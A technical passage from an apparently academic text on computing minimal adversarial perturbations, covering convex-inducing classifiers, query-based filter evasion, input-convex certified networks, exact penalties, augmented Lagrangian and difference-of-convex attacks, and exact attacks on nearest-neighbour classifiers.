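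This uncertainty limits what we can conclude from the table about which models are more robust. The first linear classifier's distortion is within about 7% of both sigmoid networks' figures, a smaller gap than the 15% error in the two-pixel example. The sigmoid figures could also be too high, since their searches may have stopped at local minima. The increase from 0.062 to 0.14 among the linear classifiers is much larger, but part of it may be search error. Strong weight decay tends to bring the scores closer together, which made the cross-entropy search overshoot more in the two-pixel example.

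## A detector with one convex class, easy to enter and hard to leave

Both classes of a two-class linear classifier are convex, so either can serve as a convex target. If the boundary bends, at most one class can be convex. For example, some anomaly detectors accept every input within a fixed distance of a centre point and flag the rest. The accepted inputs form a convex ball. The flagged class is not convex, because it surrounds the ball and a segment between two flagged inputs can pass through it.

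Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues call a classifier "convex-inducing" if it splits the inputs into two sets, one of which is convex (*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, 2010 preprint, journal version 2012). The family includes linear classifiers, ball detectors, quadratic classifiers with an ellipsoidal boundary, and detectors that accept inputs where a single-peaked (log-concave) probability density is high.

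Finding the smallest perturbation that enters a known convex class is a convex program, because the distance is a convex function and the target region is a convex set. Finding the smallest perturbation that leaves the class means minimising distance over everything outside the set, which Nelson and colleagues describe as hard in general.

### Entering and leaving a rectangle

Suppose a detector accepts an input (u, v) when |u| is at most 3 and |v| is at most 1.5. From (5, 3), the closest accepted input is (3, 1.5), at an l2 distance of 2.5. No other accepted input is as close, because the accepted set is convex: if two of its points were equally close, their midpoint would also be in the set and would be closer still.

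The penalised search finds this point, (3, 1.5), for every positive c below about 0.71. Its loss, max(0, |u| − 3, |v| − 1.5), is convex and is zero exactly on the rectangle.

Now start inside the rectangle, at (2, 0), and look for the nearest way out. Ties go to the target class, so the edge counts as outside. There are four exits that no small move along the edge can improve:

| Exit | Distance from (2, 0) |
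|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (2, −1.5) | 1.5 |
| (−3, 0) | 5 |

Of the three conditions for exactness, only the global-solution condition fails here. If the loss is the distance to the nearest edge for an input inside the rectangle and zero for an input outside, the region condition holds because the loss is zero exactly on the target region. The no-gap condition holds for every c below 1 because, as with the truncated margin loss of a linear classifier, completing the move to the target region reduces the loss by more than it increases the distance term.

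But the penalised problem has a local minimum at each of the four exits. At c = 0.5, the objective values at these minima are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 2.5. A descent method that leaves through the top edge can settle at (2, 1.5), 50% farther than necessary, and one that leaves through the left edge can settle five times as far away as necessary. As in the untargeted linear problem, no convex loss can prevent this, because the target region is not convex.

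### When the attacker knows the boundary

How hard it is to find the smallest perturbation that leaves a known convex class depends on how the class is described. If we have a list of its flat faces, we can compute the distance to each and take the smallest, as in the untargeted problem for a linear classifier. *Polyhedral Boundary Projection* (Mangasarian, 1997) shows that this method works for any norm and that each distance is easy to compute.

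A list of corner points is much less useful than a list of faces. Mangasarian's formulation of this case has a non-convex constraint. In *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems*, Freund and Orlin (1985) proved that deciding whether a ball lies inside a region given by its corners is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. If the ball is centred on the input, this is the question of whether any l2 perturbation up to a given size leaves the class. Converting the corners into faces does not help in general, because there can be far more faces than corners. With 784 inputs, the l1 ball has 1,568 corners but 2⁷⁸⁴ faces.

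If we measure the perturbation in l1, it is easy to find the smallest one that leaves the convex class, even when the class is given as a list of corners. Mangasarian does this with 2m linear programs, where m is the number of inputs. This works because the smallest l1 perturbation out of a convex class never has to change more than one input, as Nelson and colleagues prove.

The l1 ball of size C around an input x with m coordinates has 2m corners, each reached by raising or lowering one coordinate by C. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of these corners, so if all the corners belong to a convex class, the whole ball does too. Therefore, if any perturbation of size C leaves the class, at least one corner lies outside it.

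This argument assumes the inputs have no upper or lower limits. With pixel limits, the smallest l1 perturbation in the two-class linear example had to change both pixels.

The argument also depends on the norm. From the centre of the class |u| + |v| ≤ 1, changing one input reaches an exit at distance 1, but (0.5, 0.5) is an exit at an l2 distance of 0.71. For the corresponding class with m inputs, the nearest single-input exit is √m times as far away in l2 as the nearest exit overall, or 28 times as far for an image of 784 pixels.

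An ellipsoid has no flat faces, but leaving it is still tractable in l2. Suppose the class is u²/9 + v² ≤ 1 and the starting point is again (2, 0). For every point (u, v),

(u − 2)² + v² + (1 − u²/9 − v²) = (8/9)(u − 2.25)² + 0.5.

At any exit the bracket on the left is zero or negative, so the squared distance is at least 0.5. The points (2.25, 0.66) and (2.25, −0.66) lie on the boundary and reach this bound, so the minimal distance is √0.5, or about 0.71. The bracket acts as a loss with a multiplier of 1, and the no-gap condition holds even though the target region is not convex. The S-lemma guarantees that a suitable multiplier exists for the l2 distance out of any ellipsoid.

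Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, cite a 2019 result by Awasthi and colleagues on classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a threshold. A polynomial-time algorithm either proves that such a classifier is robust or finds an adversarial example. Attacking ReLU networks is NP-hard in the worst case.

### When the attacker sees only labels

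A spammer usually does not know the filter's boundary, but can send test messages to a dummy account and see which ones get through. Lowd and Meek posed this version of the problem in 2005. The attacker tries to find a perturbation whose size is within a chosen factor ρ of the minimum, using as few queries as possible. Each query returns only a label, with no score or gradient. They measure difficulty by the number of queries, which is separate from the computing time needed when the boundary is known.

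Lowd and Meek solved the problem for linear classifiers and l1 by reconstructing the boundary. Nelson and colleagues search for the perturbation directly, which lets them handle all convex-inducing classifiers. Their attacker knows one flagged input and one accepted input, and can query any point.

If the flagged class is convex, the attacker has to leave it. The l1 search starts with a lower and an upper bound on the minimal size and narrows them using the corners of l1 balls:

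1. Choose a size C between the bounds, at their geometric mean.
2. Query the corners of the l1 ball of size C around the original input.
3. If the detector flags every corner, C becomes the new lower bound.
4. If it accepts a corner, C becomes the new upper bound. Stop querying at this size, and drop every direction whose corner the detector flagged.
5. Repeat until the upper bound is at most ρ times the lower bound.

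Dropping directions in step 4 is safe because the flagged class is convex. If the detector flags both the original input and the corner at size C, it also flags every point between them, so there is no exit shorter than C in that direction.

If T is the number of rounds, the search needs at most 2mT queries. With m = 784 inputs, an initial upper bound 1,024 times the lower bound and a tolerance of 1%, T is 10 and the limit is 15,680 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a faster version, which follows one direction for about √T rounds before checking the others. Its query count grows as T + √T·m, and in this example their proof limits it to about 12,550.

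No method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of m and T, which is 784 here. With fewer, the flagged points lie in a flat slice of the input space, so a very thin convex class could contain all of them and still have an exit as close as the initial lower bound allows.

If the accepted class is convex, the attacker has to enter it, and checking corners no longer works. From (5, 3), changing only u leaves v at 3, and changing only v leaves u at 5, so neither change reaches the rectangle. Nelson and colleagues instead use a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala to test whether the accepted class contains any point within a given distance. A random walk samples points from the accepted class. If none is close enough, the method cuts the class through the centre of the samples and keeps the side facing the original input. Each cut removes at least a third of the remaining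 volume with high probability.

This takes on the order of m⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial in m, but for 784 inputs it is about 3 × 10¹⁴, far too many to send. For l1 perturbations, an attacker who sees only labels therefore has a much better guarantee for leaving a convex class than for entering one, but the method for entering also works for l2 and l-infinity.

### Why leaving in l2 can take exponentially many queries

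In l2, some convex classes require any query method to make a number of queries that grows exponentially with m. Nelson and colleagues prove this by comparing two classes that give the same answers to the queries. One is a ball of radius R around the original input, so its minimal exit is at distance R. The other is the convex hull of the queried points that the detector flagged, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Both classes contain every flagged point and exclude every accepted point.

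The hull's corners lie on or inside the surface of the ball, and its faces lie inside that surface between the corners. If none of the attacker's queries were near some direction, the hull has an exit in that direction at a distance much less than R. The attacker cannot tell which class is the real one, so an exit at distance R might be far from minimal.

To guarantee a perturbation within a factor ρ of the minimum, the queries must cover the sphere so densely that every direction lies within an angle of arccos(1/ρ) of one of them. A known bound on covering spheres then gives the minimum number of queries:

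(ρ² / (ρ² − 1))^((m − 2)/2).

The table shows this bound for three tolerances. The larger values are rounded to the nearest power of ten.

| Allowed excess over the minimum | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 million | 10⁸⁴ | 10⁶⁶⁷ |
| 10% | 1,100 | 10³⁷ | 10²⁹⁷ |
| 100% | 4 | 1.3 million | 10⁴⁹ |

The bound almost disappears when the tolerance reaches a factor of √m. The 2m corner directions are then enough, and for 784 inputs they guarantee an exit within about 28 times the minimal distance. For l-infinity, Nelson and colleagues show that any guarantee better than a factor of two also needs exponentially many queries in the worst case.

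These numbers reflect what the attacker doesn't know about the class, not computing time. An attacker who knew the class was a ball could find the minimal exit in one step by moving directly away from its centre. The bound also assumes the attacker sees no scores. An attack that can compute slopes learns far more from each evaluation, although it can still stop at an exit that isn't minimal.

### Networks with a convex score

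It is possible to build a neural network whose score is convex in the input, by ruling out the negative weights between layers that normally destroy convexity. Amos, Xu and Kolter did this in their input-convex networks, which compute each layer as

zₗ = max(0, Aₗzₗ₋₁ + Cₗx + bₗ),

where every weight in Aₗ is zero or positive from the second layer onwards. The weights Cₗ, which connect each layer directly to the input, may have either sign because they add only linear terms. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of a convex function and zero, so the final score g is convex.

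*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses such networks for malware detection and other tasks with one sensitive class. The network assigns an input to the sensitive class when g is positive and to the non-sensitive class otherwise, so the non-sensitive class is the convex one. An attacker who wants malware to pass as harmless has to move it into the convex class, which is the easy direction to analyse.

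The 2013 procedure can be exact for these networks. With log(1 + exp(g)) as the loss, the target region is the set where the loss is at most log 2. The loss is convex, so every local minimum of the penalised problem is global, and the no-gap condition holds if some allowed input has a negative score. In l2, a quadratic program can also find the answer directly. We replace each layer's equation with two inequalities, which require its units to be at least zero and at least the weighted sum in the formula. Units can then take values that are too high, but with non-negative weights this can only raise the final score. So if the program finds an input with a score of zero or less, the network's true score there is also zero or less.

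Pfrommer and colleagues use a quicker calculation that gives a certificate instead of the exact distance. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so the score cannot reach zero before the tangent plane does. No perturbation can change the label if its size is less than

g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖*,

where ∇g(x) is the list of slopes of g at x and ‖·‖* is the dual norm. This is the distance formula for a linear classifier, applied to the tangent plane.

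For g(x) = x² − 1 with a single input, the convex class runs from −1 to 1. At x = 3, the score is 8 and the slope is 6, which gives a certificate of 8/6, or about 1.33. The true distance is 2. The certificate is tighter near the boundary. At x = 1.1, it is about 0.095 and the true distance is 0.1. Far from the boundary, the certificate approaches half the true distance.

For inputs inside the convex class, the same formula gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. At x = 0.5, the score is −0.75 and the slope is 1. Moving 0.75 in the direction of the slope must leave the class, because the tangent reaches zero there and g is at least as high, but the nearest exit is only 0.5 away. The tangent therefore provides an attack on inputs in the convex class, while it certifies inputs in the sensitive class.

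A convex non-sensitive class can be too restrictive for real images, so Pfrommer and colleagues sometimes apply a fixed transformation, called a feature map, before the convex network. For photographs, they subtract an average colour μ from each pixel of the image x and give the network both x − μ and |x − μ|. The score is still convex in these features but not necessarily in the pixels, so the exact convex program no longer applies. The certificate remains valid if we divide it by the largest factor by which the map can stretch a distance, which is at most 2 in l1, √2 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity.

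The experiments covered four two-class tasks: distinguishing MNIST 3s from 8s, shirts from T-shirts, and CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, and detecting one family of malware from files stored as 512 × 512 images. In l1, the method's certified radii matched or exceeded those of the other methods on all four tasks. On the malware task, they were about 100 times larger than those from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each input. In l2 and l-infinity, the radii were comparable to those of the other methods but not the best.

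The advantage in l1 probably comes from the dual norm. An l1 certificate divides the score by the largest slope for any single pixel, which tends to shrink in bigger images because each pixel matters less. An l-infinity certificate divides by the sum of all the slopes, which tends to grow with the number of pixels.

For malware, an l1 radius of r means that an attacker cannot make the file pass as harmless by changing up to r bytes. Pfrommer and colleagues caution that this guarantee has little immediate practical value, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes without changing what the program does.

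Computing a certificate took about 0.003 seconds per malware file, compared with about 112 seconds for randomised smoothing. The digit and malware networks use no feature map, so a convex solver could also compute their exact distances, which would show how much the tangent certificates underestimate them.

A large radius is easy to get if accuracy on the other class does not matter. A network that flags everything has an infinite radius for malware but is useless. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore set the threshold so that both classes had equal accuracy before comparing radii.

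Accuracy is harder to achieve with a convex network. On cats and dogs, the network without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on its training images. Some input-convex network does classify all of these images correctly, because no cat image among them is a weighted average of the dog images, or the other way round. Finding such a network by training was still an open problem at the time of the paper.

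## A one-input ReLU network, where the guarantee fails in two ways

A neural network with one input is enough to defeat the 2013 procedure, and it is small enough to solve by hand. Let ReLU(z) stand for max(0, z). The input starts at 0 and may rise to 2, so the size of a perturbation r is r itself. The score is

h(r) = 1 − r + 5·ReLU(r − 1.2) − 24·ReLU(r − 1.5),

and the network assigns the target class when h is at most 0.

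The score falls from 1 at r = 0 to −0.2 at r = 1.2, rises to 1 at r = 1.5, and then drops to −9 at r = 2. The target region is therefore two intervals, from 1 to 1.25 and from 1.55 to 2. The minimal perturbation is r = 1.

### A gap that no penalty weight closes

With the logistic loss, the penalised problem is

minimise c·r + log(1 + exp(h(r))) over r from 0 to 2.

The region condition holds because the loss is at most log 2 exactly where h is at most 0. The table compares the answers a solver would find if it always reached the global minimum for every c with those of a local solver that moves downhill from r = 0 in small steps.

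| Penalty weight c | Global solution | Target reached? | Local solution from 0 | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 0.75 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| 0.74 | 1.71 | yes | 0 | no |
| 0.6 | 1.72 | yes | 0.59 | no |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | yes | 1 | yes, just |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | yes | 1.2 | yes |

The global solution stays at 0 until c falls to about 0.745, then jumps to about 1.71. No value of c gives the smallest adversarial perturbation, 1, so even a perfect solver returns one 71% longer than necessary. The solution lands in the second interval because the score falls so steeply there. Moving from 1 to 1.71 adds 0.71c to the distance term but cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.04.

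The lower edge of the size-loss graph from the two-class proof shows why. With loss on the horizontal axis, this curve starts at (1.31, 0), where the input is unchanged, and rises to the left through the correct answer at (0.69, 1). At a loss of 0.60, the size jumps from 1.2 to 1.56, then climbs gently to 2 as the loss approaches zero.

Solving the penalised problem for a given c means raising a straight line of slope −1/c from below until it touches the curve. At c = 0.745 the line touches at two points, (1.31, 0) and (0.04, 1.71). At a loss of 0.69 this line is only 0.83 high, below the correct answer. A steeper or flatter line touches the curve at one end or the other, but never in between. The penalised problem can reach only points on the curve's lower convex hull, the tightest convex curve that fits underneath it.

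The search can detect the problem but can't fix it. Each penalised solution still gives a lower bound on the true distance, as in the convex case, but a gap remains between the best lower bound, 0.83, and the best upper bound, 1.71. Squaring the size, as Carlini and Wagner do, doesn't help much either, because the solution then climbs gradually to about 0.82 before jumping to 1.69.

The same thing happens when people train networks under constraints. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. Minimising cos x + c·sin x instead gives π/2 for c below 1, 0 for c above 1, and a tie between the two at c = 1. They point out that checking for such a dent in advance would require knowing the trade-off curve near the constraint, which means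 solving the constrained problem first.

In the ReLU example, the local solver does better than the perfect one, but only by luck. At c = 0.5 it stops at r = 1 because the slope of the objective is zero there, and it misses the lower objective value at r = 1.73 (0.89 instead of 1.19). Missing the global minimum happens to cancel the error that the gap would have caused. In the example from Ramirez and colleagues, even a local solver would fail, because the correct x is a local *maximum* of the penalised objective at the only value of c that makes the slope zero there.

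### Exact penalties

The truncated margin loss removes the gap. The penalised problem becomes

minimise c·r + max(0, h(r)).

Between r = 0 and r = 1, the objective is 1 − (1 − c)r, which falls to c at r = 1 if c is below 1. For every larger r, the distance term alone exceeds c. The global solution is therefore r = 1 for every positive c below 1, and r = 0 for every c above 1.

This loss works because it stops decreasing once the perturbation enters the target region. A logistic loss also works if we cut it off at the boundary. With max(0, log(1 + exp(h)) − log 2), the global solution is r = 1 for every positive c below 0.5.

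This works without convexity because of a general theorem, Clarke's exact penalty principle, which is stated in *Exact Penalty Principle* (Ye, 2011). Suppose we want to minimise a function over some set, and the function never changes by more than K times the distance moved. We can then drop the restriction to the set and instead add a penalty of L times the distance to it. For any L above K, the new problem has exactly the same global solutions as the original.

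For adversarial perturbations, the function is ‖r‖, which changes by at most the distance moved, so K is 1. In the notation of the 2013 procedure, minimising c‖r‖ plus the distance to the target region gives the minimal perturbation for every c below 1. As with the truncated margin loss of a linear classifier, this is because completing the move into the region reduces the penalty by more than it increases c‖r‖.

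We can't use this penalty directly, because the distance from the original input to the target region is what the search is trying to find. We need a loss we can compute instead. Ye shows that the principle still holds if the loss is zero throughout the target region and, everywhere else, at least some positive constant γ times the distance to it. This requirement is called an error bound, and it makes the penalty exact for every c below γ. In the example, for inputs between 0 and 1, the truncated margin loss equals the distance to the target region. For inputs between 1.25 and 1.55, it is at least four times that distance, so γ is 1.

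*Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets* (2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, called global calmness, for a penalty on constraint violation to be exact for all large enough weights. The condition is that relaxing the constraint by u never improves the optimal value by more than a fixed multiple of u. In the example, relaxing h ≤ 0 to h ≤ u shortens the minimal perturbation by u, so the condition holds. With the square of the truncated margin loss, relaxing the limit from 0 to u shortens the perturbation by √u, which exceeds any fixed multiple of u when u is small enough. This is why the squared loss always fell short of the target in the linear example.

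Another of Ye's results covers every ReLU network. It guarantees an exact penalty when the constraints are linear and the allowed points form a bounded set made of finitely many flat-sided convex pieces. Because a ReLU network's score isn't linear in the pixels, we treat the truncated margin's inner quantity (the highest rival score minus the target score) as a variable alongside them. The combinations of pixels and inner quantity that the network can produce then form a set of the required kind, and the constraint that this quantity be at most zero is linear.

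So if the target region contains a valid image, the truncated margin loss meets the no-gap condition for every small enough c. The argument also covers the squared l2 norm, because its rate of change is bounded on a bounded box. For ReLU networks, this proves the equivalence that Carlini and Wagner assert.

The theorem doesn't specify how small c has to be. Suppose a score drops quickly from 1 to 0.01 by r = 0.5, then takes another unit of r to reach zero. With the truncated margin loss, the solution stops at 0.5, short of the target, until c falls below 0.01. A search over c will eventually find a small enough value, but with such a small weight, the size of the perturbation may barely affect the solver's steps while it is still lowering the loss.

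An error bound can also give a smaller c than necessary. In a worked example from *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), where the weight multiplies the penalty, the error bound guarantees exactness for weights of at least 4/√3 (about 2.31), but √3 (about 1.73) is enough.

### A nearer exit behind a rise

An exact penalty helps only if the solver finds the global minimum. To see what can go wrong, let the input also fall to −1, and add one more unit to the score:

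h(r) = 1 − r + 5·ReLU(r − 1.2) − 24·ReLU(r − 1.5) − 5·ReLU(−r − 0.2).

The size of the perturbation is now |r|. Nothing has changed to the right of −0.2. To the left of the start, the score rises from 1 to 1.2 at r = −0.2, then falls to zero at r = −0.5. Everything from −1 to −0.5 belongs to the target class, so the minimal perturbation is now −0.5, with size 0.5.

With the truncated margin loss, there is still no gap. The global solution is r = −0.5 for every positive c below 2. But a solver that starts at 0 and moves downhill will move right, because the score falls in that direction. For c below 1, it stops at r = 1. At c = 0.5, the objective is 1 at the start, 0.5 at r = 1 and 0.25 at r = −0.5. To reach r = −0.5, the solver would first have to climb to an objective of 1.3.

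The returned perturbation is twice as long as necessary, but it looks correct because it changes the label and no shorter perturbation nearby does.

For c between 1 and 2, the solver stays at its starting point, r = 0. The penalty is exact for these values, but r = 0 is a local minimum of the penalised problem and lies outside the target region. Ye warns that, without extra conditions, a local minimum of an exactly penalised problem may not be even a local solution of the original problem.

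A better loss doesn't fix this. Between −0.2 and 1.2 the score is 1 − r, the same as for a linear classifier whose nearest target point is at r = 1, so with any loss that rises with the score, a small-step solver starting at 0 moves right. Using the distance to the target region as the loss would move it left, but we can't compute that distance without first solving the problem.

Even with the distance as the penalty, r = 1 would remain a local minimum where a solver starting at, say, 0.5 could get stuck. Ye proves that every local solution of the original problem, including those that are not global solutions, remains a local minimum when we add an exact distance penalty.

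Starting from several points helps when there is only one input. At c = 0.5, a random start between −1 and 2 leads to −0.5 about 27% of the time, to 1 about 57% of the time, and to 1.55 otherwise. Ten random starts would find the minimal perturbation more than 95% of the time.

With more inputs, random starts can become very unlikely to find the best minimum. Suppose there are ten inputs, each with its own copy of the score, and the target class requires all ten scores to be at most zero. If we measure the perturbation's size in l1 and add up the ten truncated losses, the penalised problem has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, local minima. A random start has about a two-in-a-million chance of reaching the best one. In this artificial case we could solve for each input separately, but we can't do that when a network mixes its inputs.

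### Adjusting the penalty during the search

Augmented Lagrangian methods replace the fixed weight with a multiplier μ that changes during the search, and they add a second penalty that grows with the violation. A common version for the narrower network is

minimise r + (max(0, μ + 2h(r))² − μ²)/4.

After each minimisation, μ becomes max(0, μ + 2h). It rises if the perturbation missed the target and falls if it went too far inside. Starting with μ = 0, the first solution is r = 0.5, where h is also 0.5. This sets μ to 1, and the second solution is r = 1, the correct answer, after which μ stops changing.

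This method closes the gap without the kink that the truncated margin loss has at the boundary. At μ = 1, going deeper into the target region can lower the objective by at most 0.25, which isn't enough to offset the extra distance to the second interval. However, the method improves only the global solutions, and in the wider network it still moves right from 0 and returns 1 instead of −0.5.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, adapted this approach to image classifiers. The textbook version solves each inner problem approximately before updating μ, which they found too slow for attacks that normally take a few hundred steps. Their attack, called ALMA, works differently:

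1. It updates μ and the image together at every step, without waiting for the inner problem to converge.
2. It averages μ over recent steps, because sudden jumps in μ made the search unstable. On one MNIST digit, averaging reduced the final l2 size from 2.13 to 1.71.
3. Every ten steps, it strengthens the second penalty by 20% if it has found no adversarial image and the constraint has not improved by at least 5%.
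4. It returns the smallest adversarial image it has seen.

They also divide the margin between scores by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect the constraint.

The main gain was speed. On CIFAR-10, ALMA found perturbations with a median l2 size of 0.38, averaged over three networks, using 1,000 evaluations of the network and its slope per image. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 0.40 with about 8,000 evaluations. Rony's thesis, *Optimization Problems for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), extended the method to semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and the attack must handle millions of constraints at once.

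The textbook method can converge to the minimal perturbation under standard conditions if the solver finds the global minimum of each inner problem. If the solver finds only local minima, the final answer may be local too. That theory doesn't cover ALMA's merged updates, which Rony and colleagues support with experiments. In those experiments, ALMA didn't always find the minimum. For l1 perturbations on ImageNet, its median perturbation size was 12.10, compared with 7.58 for FMN, another attack, although FMN failed on about 6% of the images and ALMA succeeded on all of them.

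Adjusting the multiplier can also fail in other ways. Ramirez and colleagues applied a related Lagrangian method, without the second penalty, to their cosine problem. It found the correct answer at every constraint level they tested, but only when the update rule damped changes in the multiplier strongly enough.

### Splitting the score into convex parts

A different approach uses the fact that we can write any ReLU network's score as p − q, where p and q are both convex. If the input to a unit is a − b, with a and b convex, the unit's output is max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b, which is again a difference of two convex functions. Positive weights preserve this form, and negative weights swap the two parts, so we can work through the network layer by layer. For the wider network, we can simply collect the terms:

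p(r) = 1 − r + 5·ReLU(r − 1.2)

q(r) = 24·ReLU(r − 1.5) + 5·ReLU(−r − 0.2).

The truncated margin loss is then max(p, q) − q. The difference-of-convex algorithm, or DCA, minimises the penalised objective as follows:

1. Replace the subtracted q with its tangent at the current r.
2. Find the global minimum of the resulting convex problem.
3. Repeat from the new r until it stops changing.

Because q never falls below its tangent, each convex problem's objective is at least as large as the true objective everywhere, and the two are equal at the current r. The true objective therefore never rises from one step to the next.

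*DC-Programming for Neural Network Optimizations* (Awasthi and Mao, 2023) gave an explicit split for computing adversarial attacks and reported that DCA was effective in experiments. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) took a similar approach for two-layer networks, splitting each unit's activation function.

*Difference of Convex (DC) approach for neural network approximation* (2026) notes that the convex problems can be linear programs for ReLU networks. In an attack, this requires measuring the perturbation in the l1 or l-infinity norm. *CDiNN* (2021) notes that DCA finishes in finitely many steps when both convex parts are piecewise linear.

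DCA can still miss the global minimum. At r = 0, q and its slope are both zero, so the tangent gives no information about the target region on the left. For c below 1, the convex problem has its minimum at r = 1, where the tangent is also zero, so the algorithm stops. Starting to the left of −0.2 leads to the correct answer, −0.5, and starting to the right of 1.5 leads to 1.55. Ordinary descent gives the same answers from the same starting intervals.

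DCA can even stop at a local maximum. At r = −0.2, q has a kink, and any slope from −5 to 0 gives a valid tangent. At c = 0.5, a tangent of slope −1.5 makes the convex problem flat around −0.2, so DCA may stay there, although the objective falls in both directions. *A Globally Convergent Algorithm for Neural Network Parameter Optimization* (2024) gives a way to detect and escape such points. The stopping point is a local solution if every valid slope of the subtracted function is also a valid slope of the other convex part. If some slope is not, restarting with it lowers the objective. At −0.2, restarting with slope −5 leads to −0.5, but restarting with slope 0 leads to 1.

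*FeTa* (2018), which uses DCA to shrink trained networks, says DCA is only guaranteed to reach local minima, but cites a report by DCA's inventors that it often finds the global one. In this literature, "global convergence" usually means that an algorithm converges from any starting point, not that it finds the global minimum.

### What a global search has to do

A global search is easy for the one-input network. The kinks at −0.2, 1.2 and 1.5 divide the range into four pieces, and the score is linear on each. The closest target points in the four pieces are −0.5, 1, 1.2 and 1.55, so the minimal perturbation is −0.5. The same method works in principle for any ReLU network, but n units have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical as n grows.

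An exact penalty doesn't remove this work. Norkin (2023) proposes a penalty that gives the new problem the same local and global minima as the original, even when the allowed set isn't convex. He then solves the new problem with branch and bound, which divides the space into parts and discards those it can prove don't contain the best answer, and uses local descent inside the parts that remain.

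## Nearest-neighbour rules and networks that encode logic

A target region can be far from convex and still be easy to search if it consists of a manageable number of convex pieces. We can find the closest point in each piece with a convex program, then keep the closest of these points. The one-input ReLU network had only four pieces, but we can still compute the exact answer for a nearest-neighbour classifier with tens of thousands. In larger ReLU networks, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, and no known method avoids exponential work in every case.

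### One program per training point

A one-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and gives each input z the label of the closest one, measured in l2. An input is at least as close to a stored point p as to another stored point q when ‖z − p‖² ≤ ‖z − q‖². The ‖z‖² terms cancel, which leaves a linear inequality:

2(q − p)·z ≤ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

The inputs closer to a stored point p than to another stored point q lie on one side of the plane halfway between them. The inputs closer to p than to any other stored point therefore form a convex cell with flat faces, and the target region is the union of the cells of all stored points with a wrong label.

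Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, turn this into an exact method. For each stored point p with a different label from the input x, they solve one quadratic program:

minimise ‖r‖₂² subject to x + r being at least as close to p as to every stored point with x's own label.

The program does not compare p with other wrongly labelled points. If one of them is closer than p, the label is still wrong.

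Take three training points: (0, 0) is blue, and (4, 0) and (0, 6) are red. The input (1, 0) is blue, and there are two ways to make it red:

- To be at least as close to (4, 0) as to (0, 0), the first coordinate must be at least 2. The closest such point is (2, 0), at a distance of 1.
- To be at least as close to (0, 6) as to (0, 0), the second coordinate must be at least 3. The closest such point is (1, 3), at a distance of 3.

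The minimal perturbation therefore has length 1. The red region is not convex, so a search that made only small improvements could get stuck at (1, 3). Solving both programs avoids this.

With n training points there are fewer than n programs, and each takes polynomial time, so the whole method does too. Computing the full map of cells, known as a Voronoi diagram, would be much slower, because the time grows roughly as n to the power of half the number of inputs, or n³⁹² for a 784-pixel image. For l1 and l-infinity perturbations, the programs are linear. Pixel limits, which Wang and colleagues leave out, would only add more linear constraints.

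Searching only in the directions of training points of another class can miss the minimal perturbation, although Sitawarin and Wagner had claimed that it always points straight at one. Suppose the only stored points are (0, 0), which is blue, and (0, 6), which is red, and the input is (8, 0). Moving straight towards the red point changes the label at (4, 3), a distance of 5, but moving straight up changes it at (8, 3), a distance of 3. The ratio of the first distance to the second grows without limit as the input moves farther right.

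Measuring the distance to each halfway plane isn't enough either. With blue points at (0, 0) and (6, 6), a red point at (6, 0) and the input at (1, 5), the two halfway planes are each at a distance of 2 from the input. But the input has to cross both to become red, so the closest red input is the corner where they meet, (3, 3), at a distance of 2.83. In a sample of 100 programs for MNIST, an average of about 50 planes met at the solution.

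The distance to a single plane is still a valid lower bound, and Wang and colleagues use it to skip most of the programs. They start with the training points closest to the input that have a different label, and skip a program if its lower bound exceeds the best perturbation so far. In the three-point example, the first program gives 1, and the second can be skipped because it cannot give less than 3. For each MNIST image, about 54,000 training images have other labels, but Wang and colleagues needed to solve an average of 2.53 programs.

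The table compares the exact answer with several bounds, averaged over 100 MNIST test images.

| Method | Average l2 size |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from single planes | 1.370 |
| Exact | 1.491 |
| First program only | 1.530 |
| Attack on a smoothed version of the classifier | 1.616 |
| Best of ten straight lines towards images of other classes | 1.755 |
| Straight line towards the average image of another class | 4.561 |

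The exact method took 178 seconds for all 100 images, only slightly longer than the 164 seconds for the attack on the smoothed version.

The number of programs grows much faster when the classifier takes a majority vote among the K nearest points. For K = 3 and two classes, there is one program for each choice of two red points that must be among the three nearest and one blue point that may be the third. With 6,000 points of each colour, that makes about 10¹¹ programs, and for K = 9 there are more than 10³⁰.

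Wang and colleagues therefore compute only bounds for K above 1. Their lower bound uses the fact that, for K = 3, at least two red points must each be closer than all but one of the blue points. They use the halfway planes to calculate how far the input must move for that to happen, without solving any programs. On MNIST 0s and 8s, their upper bound was 10% above the lower bound for K = 1 and 73% above it for K = 9.

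### Counting the pieces of a ReLU network

Finding the closest target point within one linear piece of a ReLU network takes the same kind of convex program as for a linear classifier, plus a linear inequality for each unit to keep it on or off. An exact search done this way has to cover every piece.

The number of pieces depends on the number of inputs and layers as well as the number of units. In a network with one hidden layer, each of the n units switches at a hyperplane. In a space of m dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

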